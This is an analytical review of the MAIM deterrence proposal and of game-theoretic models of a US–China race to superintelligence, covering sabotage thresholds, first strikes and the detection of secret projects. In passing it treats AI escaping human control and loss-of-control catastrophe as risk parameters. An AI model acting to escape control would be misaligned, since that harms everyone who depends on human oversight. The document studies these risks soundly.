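MAIM is a temporary arrangement, which Hendrycks and Khoja hope will prevent destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to one they can verify better. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues allow for an eventual intelligence recursion, provided that it proceeds slowly and several states supervise it. Hendrycks told Frazier that states would block a recursion unless it came on more agreeable terms, such as a clear agreement to share the benefits, and that such a recursion would come much later. In the meantime, he said, states could compete in robotics, chip-making and drones.

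The threats target a fast recursion by one state alone, and the ban would end once states agreed on how to carry out a recursion together. The weaker power has reason to prefer this standoff to losing a race, because delay preserves its bargaining position. The leader has less reason to accept it, because it gives up a possible victory for a share of the result. The plan also depends more on inspections in its later stage. During the standoff, states need only enough information to detect a forbidden project, but to supervise a shared recursion they would have to follow the research closely.

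### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely for that allusion, and that MAIM and MAD differ in many ways. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that each is either absent or doubtful under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja object to this test because, they argue, a state retaliates after an attack under MAD but disrupts a project beforehand under MAIM. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The last column of the table shows how much each difference still matters if one accepts their objection.

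| What made nuclear deterrence work | AI projects, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Does it matter if sabotage comes first? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable trigger | No development clearly calls for a response | Yes |
| The victim can see missiles coming | Developers may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge them | Yes |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | Less |
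| Forces survive to retaliate | Unclear | Less |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move | Yes, since sabotage must still work |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI may escape control | It is a reason for sabotage |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms | Yes |

The objection therefore answers some of the criticism but leaves the problems of red lines, detection, effectiveness and shared understanding. The commenter who defends MAIM concedes that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

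Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Peace between the superpowers held because neither could gain by striking first. A president who received a warning of incoming missiles could wait to see whether it was false, because enough submarines would survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to respond. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

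*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the difference into a formula. Suppose that a state is considering a nuclear first strike. V is the prize for disarming the enemy, D is the damage the state suffers if the strike fails, I is the cost of preparing it and π is the probability that it succeeds. A state that waits survives and loses nothing, so a strike pays only if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, or equivalently V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

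Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 12 to justify it. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 910. Secure retaliatory forces push π, the chance of success, so close to zero that no realistic prize is large enough.

In a race to AGI, waiting is no longer safe. A state that waits may be dominated by the winner, or may suffer alongside it if the winner loses control of its AI. Suppose that waiting has an expected loss of 100 instead of zero, and that racing offers even odds with the same D and I. The expected loss from racing would then be only 51 even if the prize were worthless, so the state should race. Threats of sabotage can reverse this result only if they make racing likely to fail and also assure each state that its rival will fail if it races. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which makes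 waiting safe even when it comes late, sabotage must come before the rival succeeds.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair point about the source of the danger. Mistakes on the lower steps of the ladder would also do far less damage than mistakes with nuclear weapons, since a needless cyberattack might set the victim back only a few weeks. But the victim might retaliate, and Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a false alarm could set off escalation that neither side wanted.

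### Delaney's three premises

Delaney later restated the case for MAIM as a chain of three premises and estimated how likely each is to be true. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia might have an even stronger motive for sabotage because it cannot compete in AI.

| Premise | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
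| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

The product, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, is about 25 percent. He can multiply the credences even though the premises influence one another, because the second and third are conditional on the earlier premises. Modest changes affect the result considerably, which would be 51 percent if each credence were 80 percent and about 13 percent if each were 50 percent.

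The 25 percent is Delaney's estimate of the chance that this whole sequence will occur and slow AI development by at least six months. He treats whether a stable balance will last as a separate question, which depends on whether states can verify each other's compliance well enough to prevent a secret breakout. A six-month delay would fall well short of the years that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for.

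The figure may be too low in another respect, because the second premise, as Delaney defines it, holds only if Chinese attacks actually cause a delay. If American leaders expected sabotage and so never started to race, MAIM would have achieved its purpose without any attacks, yet the premise would be false. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to end up backing down. His estimate therefore applies more to a confrontation in which China has to prove it is serious than to deterrence that works from the start.

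He also separates predicting that MAIM will happen from recommending that states bring it about. To assess the recommendation, he compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and a race that the United States runs without Chinese interference. The choice depends on how bad one thinks nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of escalation, but there is much less reason to if one expects researchers to solve the problem anyway.

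### What would be forbidden?

MAIM would forbid "destabilizing" AI projects, a term that Hendrycks and colleagues do not define precisely. Not every dangerous capability qualifies. Hendrycks told Frazier that AI that could help make biological weapons would mainly empower terrorists, so the great powers have a reason to cooperate on keeping it from terrorists. AI that could locate nuclear submarines or make missile defence work is more likely to provoke sabotage, because it would give one great power an advantage over another.

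The clearest proposed line is the intelligence recursion. Hendrycks's example, quoted by Abecassis, is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a recursion to take months, and expects rivals to be able to see and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists humans.

Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on earlier work by Mazarr:

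1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It has a credible ability to carry out the threat.
5. It has a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side could gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

The first three concern the line, which Abecassis considers MAIM's major weakness. The last four concern the threat itself, including whether sabotage would harm a determined state enough to change its mind.

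A recursion meets the first condition fairly well, since it is the most plausible route to a sudden, decisive lead. But a state could come close to a recursion without starting one. By August 2026, for example, AI was completing 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision. No particular percentage, whether 26, 60 or 90, marks the start of a recursion. A developer could also insist that its research was not fully automated because a few employees approved the AI systems' decisions, even if each approval took seconds and changed nothing.

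This invites what strategists call salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. Few governments would attack another country's datacentres because AI had taken over a slightly larger share of the coding. But if they let each step pass, they may never find a better moment to object. Delaney imagines the United States gradually adding chips and lengthening its training runs, so that China never sees an abrupt change.

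Even if both sides agreed on a number, a foreign intelligence service would find it difficult to monitor a rival's models from a distance. Training a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not the developer intended that. Even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. They can also extend its abilities after training, for instance by connecting it to new tools, so a test during development may not reveal what it will be able to do six months later.

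The line also leaves little warning. Abecassis argues that a state that waits until thousands of AI systems are running the research is reacting about as late as it can. In the earlier example, a developer's pace of research rises steadily and reaches ten times today's level after 18 months. In the first six months it makes about nine months of progress at today's pace, only three months more than it would have made anyway, and a rival could easily attribute the difference to a good model release. In the last six months it makes three and a half years of progress. The evidence is therefore weakest early on, when a response would do the most good, and by the time it is unmistakable the developer may be almost finished.

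Inspections could make up for some of this, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states "leverage to demand transparency measures". Suppose that China threatens to sabotage any American recursion unless the United States admits inspectors. That threat is credible only if China can detect a recursion, which it may need the inspectors to do. China could instead threaten other targets, such as datacentres with no clear link to dangerous research or assets that have nothing to do with AI. Abecassis calls this a form of blackmail that states have reason to resist, and adds that China would have to be very suspicious of any information it gained this way.

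### Can an unclear line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line announced in advance. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems willing to find out. Many laws require "reasonable" conduct without defining it, and people still adjust their behaviour. Delaney argues that no one has specified exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would shoot.

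They accept that a line can be too vague, and say a threat to attack any project that reaches "AGI" would not work. They say states can counter salami slicing by clarifying an ambiguous line through continuing talks. If talks fail, early steps up the escalation ladder show the target that it has gone too far. China would not begin with missiles, and a limited cyberattack would give the United States time to reconsider.

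The comparisons support part of this. A government that does not know where the danger begins may stay further from it than a precise line would require. But in each comparison the threatening side can wait for the offence. The United States can identify a blackout after it happens and then retaliate, and a court can decide after an accident whether the driver was reasonable. MAIM requires a state to act before a rival's project succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to act. An ambiguous line therefore leaves the threatening state unsure when to act, as well as the target unsure when to stop.

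Another difficulty with using early escalation to send a message is that the target must know who sent it and why. Hendrycks and Khoja say elsewhere in the same essay that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state that expects sabotage will be deterred whether or not it can tell who is responsible. That may be true when sabotage is used as an obstacle, but it doesn't help a state that wants to send a message. Engineers may mistake well-hidden sabotage for a technical fault, fix it and carry on. To communicate, the state must either attack openly or admit what it has done, which gives up deniability, the main attraction of the lower steps, and makes retaliation more likely.

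If a recursion took months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a rival that noticed early could probably fit in several rounds of escalation lasting weeks each. It would have time for far fewer if it spent the first six months establishing that a recursion had begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to the circularity problem is better. They argue that deterrence can start with states' existing spying and cyber capabilities and develop into a system of verification. A government can become suspicious without full knowledge, and it can observe some things without inspectors, such as whether a rival refuses to negotiate or starts to fortify its datacentres. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat persistent refusal and fortification as confirmation of hostile intent. This solves the circularity problem as long as espionage works well enough at the start. It also means that a state with no hostile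 intent could be attacked because it guarded its commercial secrets too closely.

The reply shows that threats without a precise line could slow a race. It does not show that they would reliably stop a state before it began a recursion, because the threatening state would still have to decide, on incomplete evidence, which of many small steps to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja partly allow for this. They say that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, better transparency could help states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis would start with earlier lines, limiting advanced chip-making or the concentration of compute in datacentres. Both are easier to see, but limiting them would delay some of the benefits of AI.

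The talks on which the reply depends have barely begun. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that on November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Earlier that week *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Companies in both countries are openly working towards the line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The joint guardrails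 set no public limit on automated research.

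## When does holding back pay better than racing?

A balance between AI powers will last only if their governments conclude that a bid for dominance is a worse bet than living with rivals. Four quantities decide this:

- V is the value of dominance.
- S is the value of holding back. It equals the value of the balance as long as the rival holds back too.
- q is the probability that rivals successfully sabotage the bid.
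- C is the cost that successful sabotage adds beyond the lost project, such as wrecked datacentres or a wider conflict.

A state that races gets V if sabotage fails. If sabotage succeeds, the state is back in the balance but has also paid C, which leaves it with S − C. Racing therefore pays if

(1 − q)V + q(S − C) > S, or equivalently q < (V − S) / (V − S + C).

Suppose, for illustration, that dominance is worth 100 and the balance 40. If a racer whose bid is sabotaged loses only its project (C = 0), the fraction is 60/60, so sabotage deters only if it is certain to succeed. Even a bid with a 95 percent chance of failure has an expected value of 43, slightly more than the 40 from holding back. If the racer loses a further 20 (C = 20), the fraction is 60/80, and sabotage deters if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time.

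Now suppose that success also carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −100, such as the winner losing control of its AI. Success is then worth only 60 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100), and a 50 percent chance of sabotage is enough to deter the state from racing. If the chance of catastrophe were 30 percent, success would be worth no more than the balance, and the state would have no reason to race even without threats.

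Deterrence by denial depends on q, the chance that sabotage succeeds, and deterrence by punishment depends on C, the cost it adds. The lower one is, the higher the other must be to deter racing. Without the risk of catastrophe, sabotage that succeeds half the time must add a cost of 60 to deter. If it succeeds only a quarter of the time, it must add 180, nearly twice the value of dominance.

Fear of the rival weakens restraint because it lowers S. Suppose a state gets 0 if its rival dominates it. If the state sees a 50 percent chance that the rival will race and win, holding back is worth only 20 on average. Each row of the table changes one thing in the row above.

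| Situation | Success is worth | Holding back is worth | Added cost of sabotage | Sabotage deters if it succeeds more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state loses only its project | 100 | 40 | 0 | Never, unless certain |
| Sabotage does further damage | 100 | 40 | 20 | 75% of the time |
| Success carries a 20% risk of catastrophe | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| The rival has a 50% chance of dominating | 60 | 20 | 20 | 67% |
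| The rival is sure to dominate | 60 | 0 | 20 | 75% |

If the rival's bid carries the same 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the state that held back is exposed to that risk too. Holding back is then worth −20, and sabotage must succeed more than 80 percent of the time for holding back to be the better choice. The risk of catastrophe can therefore discourage a state from starting a race but push it to join one already under way. These figures assume the state would win if nobody stopped it, so they exaggerate the appeal of racing for a state that is far behind.

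A state's ability to sabotage its rival has the opposite effect. If the state could stop the rival's bid 75 percent of the time, holding back in the last row would be worth 30 instead of 0, and the threshold would fall from 75 to 60 percent. *Against racing to AGI* notes that mutual deterrence slows both sides, while a race gives each a reason to speed up.

### If sabotage costs no more than stopping

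Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and a third RAND colleague object that even a credible threat might not deter. They argue that halting a project has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its programme either way. In the inequality, this makes C zero, so the state might as well try.

The objection is strongest against covert sabotage, because a developer can restart a training run from the last version it saved before the damage. The objection is weaker against an attack that destroys datacentres, because a state that halts voluntarily keeps its chips for other work and avoids a conflict. But the steps that do the most damage are also the most likely to start a war.

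Abecassis similarly expects sabotage to delay a project more often than it defeats one, and doubts that a delay would deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. The inequality also covers repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 70 percent chance of being stopped, and the state loses 20 with each failure but can keep trying, it fails 2.3 times on average before it succeeds. It loses about 47 in total and ends up with 53, which is still better than the 40 it gets by holding back. The threshold remains 75 percent, because the state faces the same choice after a failure as it did before. Below that threshold, the state does better to keep trying until it succeeds, so sabotage only delays it.

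Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. If rivals threatened the riskiest methods most severely, even a state determined to race might choose safer ones. It would also have to protect its project with money it could otherwise spend on research.

Safer methods can help deterrence because they give the state a third option. If slower development that rivals tolerate is worth 50, the threshold for deterring a dash falls from 75 to 71 percent. Protection, however, can weaken deterrence. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success, racing is worth 36 and the state holds back. If the state can spend 10 on protection that cuts that chance to 50 percent, racing is worth 50 after the expense. Protection drains the research budget, but a state will pay for it if it makes the bid worthwhile.

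Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected escalating sabotage. Abecassis grants that a cautious government might choose not to race even when racing looks better on average, because it dreads losing a huge investment or starting a conflict. If it values dominance at 70 when weighing the gamble, the threshold falls from 75 to 60 percent. But he adds that fear of falling behind could make leaders accept more risk than usual. Mazarr does not find the threat of sabotage credible at all, which in these terms means that the target will assume q is low.

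### When a shared disaster restrains both sides

The inequality treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, whereas in game-theoretic models both states choose how to act. Most of these models leave out sabotage and focus on speed and caution.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that choose at the same time between steady development and an accelerated programme that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one will build AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, k, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

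When the rival is steady, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, for an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds k, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If k is larger, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and the countries face a coordination problem.

For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's payoff for two values of the shared cost.

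| What the countries do | Shared cost 10 | Shared cost 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay steady | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| It stays steady and the rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

When the shared loss from a disaster is 10 points, a country does 6 points better by accelerating alone than under mutual restraint. When the loss is 20, it does 4 points worse. But if its rival accelerates, the country does 16 points better by accelerating too, in both cases. It then bears the shared loss whatever it does, so a larger disaster would not change that choice. In this model, a greater danger can therefore make restraint possible, but it cannot rule out a race.

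This result depends on the assumption that one racing country is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racing country added to the risk. If the shared loss were 20 with one such country and 40 with two, the last entry in the right-hand column would be 20. Holding back would then score higher than racing, by 24 to 20, even against a rival that raced.

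Mutual restraint is also easier when a follower can quickly copy the leader, because B is then larger and being first is worth less. Raising B from 20 to 60 halves the gain from accelerating alone, from 16 to 8, so even a shared cost of 10 is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium. The fast following seen in AI until recently therefore favours restraint, while recursive self-improvement that let the leader pull away would make it harder.

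*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the assumptions of people who want to race. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. A race would then endanger a state in three ways. Rivals might attack the state to stop it, the state might lose control of an AI able to defeat any army, and the few people who controlled the AI might seize power at home.

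In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This makes the game a trust dilemma, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, while one that expects its rival to race does better by racing. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could change these payoffs when survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs.

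They also show how a state might rationally risk human extinction. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. In that case, either China would dominate or everyone would lose control. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control will race, because 10 percent is less than 20. If inspections cut the chance that China builds a superintelligence to 5 percent, the same government would hold back, even though its own technology was no safer.

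Much of the difference between the two models comes from how much a state gains by winning the race. In Katzke and Futerman's model, states want to survive, so they gain little from dominating others. A government that also wanted to dominate might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2, which would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates the risk at which one game turns into the other. If W is the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a disaster and p the chance that the winner loses control, a state that races against a pausing rival expects (1 − p)W − pD. If both pause, each gets 0. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if D equals W and 10 percent if D is nine times W. In the example at the start of this section, the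 threshold was 30 percent because the balance was worth 40 instead of 0.

The value of losing does not appear in this formula, and the post correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a state fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival before it holds back. Suppose winning is worth 100, a disaster is worth −900, p is 20 percent, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If losing is worth −100, a state should pause when it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will pause. If losing is worth −300, it needs to be about 62 percent confident. An agreement to pause would still be stable if each side trusted the other to keep it, but that trust would be harder to establish.

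### When the rival is about to deploy

David Tan studies a later moment in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are close to building AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. Let V now be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss each state suffers if it is not, I the cost of deployment and s the follower's share of the benefits. The payoffs are:

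Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state deploys if (1 − 2s)πV > I, regardless of the size of the disaster.

Suppose that AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each state 500 and the follower gets nothing. Each state is willing to deploy once AGI is worth more than 12.5. But the leader can expect to gain only if AGI is worth more than 137.5, and the two states together only if it is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 137.5 the "suicide region", because fear of coming second drives a state to deploy at an expected loss. If a disaster costs 1,000 instead, the upper limit rises to 262.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so the region widens and neither state becomes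 less willing to deploy.

A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry, and the more it fears a disaster, the sooner it deploys. Suppose it believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 500, the state thinks deploying first reduces the expected loss by 50. That alone exceeds the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

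Tan considers two remedies. A regulator could require the leader to post a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified AGI. To make the leader as cautious as the two states together should be, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one state, which Tan admits nobody could pay. Alternatively, the states could agree in advance to share the benefits. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48 percent of them, which would leave the leader almost no reward for coming first. The leader would also have to honour the agreement after it had gained the power to break it.

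Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough danger makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, whereas Tan finds that the danger deters nobody. Tan explains that their model covers the time before a race, when both countries can still choose restraint, while his begins once the race is under way. Their mathematics is consistent with his, since the shared loss in their table also stops mattering once the rival accelerates. In practice, Tan and Abraham's team disagree about whether a government can still expect its rival to hold back.

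Tan's result also requires that waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster. If a state that waits has a 50 percent chance of stopping its rival's deployment through sabotage, waiting avoids half of the expected disaster. The value at which the state is willing to deploy then rises from 12.5 to 75, and it rises further if the disaster is worse. Reliable monitoring could also help if it showed that the rival was years away from AGI. But Tan expects a sprint once monitoring shows that a rival is close, because a state that is about to lose everything may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

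### A leader and a laggard

The models so far assume equal rivals, but Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead. Each state can race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If a state wins without causing a catastrophe, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, everyone loses a multiple of the value of a safe win. Racing makes victory more likely, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on expert surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

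For two equal rivals, pausing alongside a pausing rival pays if the cost of a catastrophe is at least

W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1.

Here σ measures technological uncertainty, meaning how much luck, as well as capability, determines who wins. If the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, mutual restraint is possible when a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state to pause even while its rival races, a catastrophe must be about 8.9 times as bad. The table applies the formulas to equal rivals and to a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning if both choose the same policy.

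| Catastrophe compared with a safe win | Equal rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | Both race | Both race |
| 3 times as bad | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 times as bad | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 times as bad | Both pause | Both pause |

A clear leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway. A laggard will probably lose unless it takes risks, so it may race while the leader pauses. If the potential catastrophe is bad enough to deter the laggard too, both pause without needing to trust each other. Equal rivals depend on trust over a much wider range of severity, so in this model a balance between equals is harder to keep peaceful than one with a clear leader.

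Greater uncertainty also favors holding back. If σ doubles to 0.2, cutting corners brings less benefit, and the two thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller winner's advantage has a similar effect.

However, the model makes pausing unusually attractive because it assumes that a state that pauses keeps some chance of winning and that, if it wins, its superintelligence will be perfectly safe. If both states pause, one still gets superintelligence and there is no catastrophe. A real moratorium might last for decades without solving the control problem, and a government that expected this would value a pause less.

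### Repeated choices, sabotage and first strikes

States make these choices repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier because a state that cheats today can expect its rival to retaliate tomorrow. But if everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation unravels. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

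AGI makes this harder because whoever builds it may end the game. In their repeated version, Abraham and colleagues suppose that a round passes without AGI with probability p. Until AGI arrives, countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If the countries stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when steady development earns more per round than accelerating alone, by a margin greater than

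((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − k).

In the earlier example with a shared cost of 10, the last bracket is 16 − 10 = 6. If each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, steady development needs to earn only 0.7 more per round, but at 50 percent it needs to earn 6 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems closer, which agrees with Tan's warning about a final sprint. Steady development may not earn more at all, since companies that release better models sooner tend to win customers.

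In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds sabotage to the choices open to the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage each other, just as both states raced in the prisoner's dilemma at the start. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make its use unnecessary, but in Root's equilibrium both countries carry it out.

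Root then adds three features that each make the rivalry worse: "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike. Repeated play is usually expected to encourage restraint, but it restrains a state only if its rival will still be able to punish it later. A wonder weapon or a successful first strike could remove that ability. The outlook improves when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. These risks could make cooperation worthwhile, particularly on nonproliferation.

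Root's result also shows a gap in the basic inequality, which treats q as fixed. If a state sabotages its rival because it gains from doing so, whether or not the rival is racing, the rival risks incurring C even when it holds back. If sabotage is equally likely either way, the threat gives the rival no reason to hold back, so deterrence requires the saboteur to stop when the rival stops racing.

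### What assumed payoffs can show

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the prize, the rival and the future.

| Model | Main result | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Restraint is possible if the shared cost exceeds the gain from being faster | A larger advantage for the winner |
| Katzke and Futerman | Both states prefer restraint if they can trust each other | Governments that value dominance as well as survival |
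| Tan | A shared disaster deters nobody once the race is on | A way to stop the rival, or a shared prize |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both pause if a catastrophe is bad enough | Doubt that a pause would make superintelligence safe |
| Root | Both sides sabotage each other | Shared risks that build up over time |

These results show that racing is not always rational, because a plausible chance of disaster can make restraint an equilibrium. But even a terrible danger may not stop a race, since a state that expects its rival to go ahead may gain nothing by holding back.

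We cannot tell from the models which of these situations the United States and China are in, because nobody has measured the payoffs. Tan points out that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 as researchers were warning of extinction, and considers this consistent with his model. But governments would have behaved the same way if they had not believed the warnings or had cared mostly about economic growth.

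Roussel and colleagues look for evidence in changing perceptions, since leaders act on what they believe. They cite a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This shows that concern has spread, but a government gives up little by signing a declaration. It would be better evidence if a government gave up something valuable, such as a large training run, because it feared losing control.

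The forum post relies on the views of AI company heads, noting that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. By the post's formula, that risk is enough for mutual restraint if they consider a disaster more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But the formula depends on how the person making the decision values these outcomes, and a company head may value winning differently from a president. One commenter on the post observed that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see it as a chance to live indefinitely, which would make winning sooner worth far more to them.

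Most of the models also leave out factors that could change the result. They include only two players, although Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make a moratorium harder. They assume that both sides know the payoffs, unlike models of hidden information, and they omit the deals that states might strike to avoid a fight, which bargaining models of war include. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker. In practice, an American president faces an election every four years, and the short-term decisions that help win it may conflict with the country's long-term interests.

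## Could a rival advance in secret?

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is a weak deterrent if the rival can finish the project undetected. The chance that sabotage succeeds is the chance of detecting the project multiplied by the chance that an attack on a detected project works. In an earlier example, sabotage had to succeed more than 75 percent of the time to deter a state from racing. If attacks on detected projects work 90 percent of the time, the threatening state must detect more than 83 percent of projects.

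### How visibility can keep the peace

Political scientists have long regarded a large, rapid shift in power as a cause of preventive war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most such shifts come from military investments, which a state could choose not to make. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to finish it in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

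A game much simpler than Debs and Monteiro's shows how this works. State A chooses whether to start a secret AI project, and State B chooses whether to attack. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B does not attack | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A has no project | 0, 0 | −20, −20 |
| A has a project | 30, −60 | −30, −20 |

If B can see everything, it attacks whenever A has a project, because it would lose 20 by attacking and 60 by letting the project continue. A would lose 30 if attacked, so it doesn't start one, and B has no reason to attack.

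This peace breaks down if B can see nothing. A would start a project if it expected no attack, and B would attack if it expected a project. But if B were certain to attack, A would not waste resources on a project, and B would then have nothing to attack. In the only equilibrium, A starts a project a third of the time and B attacks three-quarters of the time, so two-thirds of B's attacks hit a state that has no project. If an attack reduced B's payoff by only 10, A would start a project just a sixth of the time, but B would attack as often as before, and five-sixths of its attacks would hit a state that has no project.

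B can sometimes deter a secret project even if it isn't certain to detect it. Suppose that B detects a project with probability d, never raises a false alarm, and attacks every project it detects and nothing else. If A gains 30 from an undetected project and loses 30 from one that B attacks, A's expected payoff from starting a project is 30(1 − d) − 30d. This is negative when d exceeds 50 percent, so A does better not to start one.

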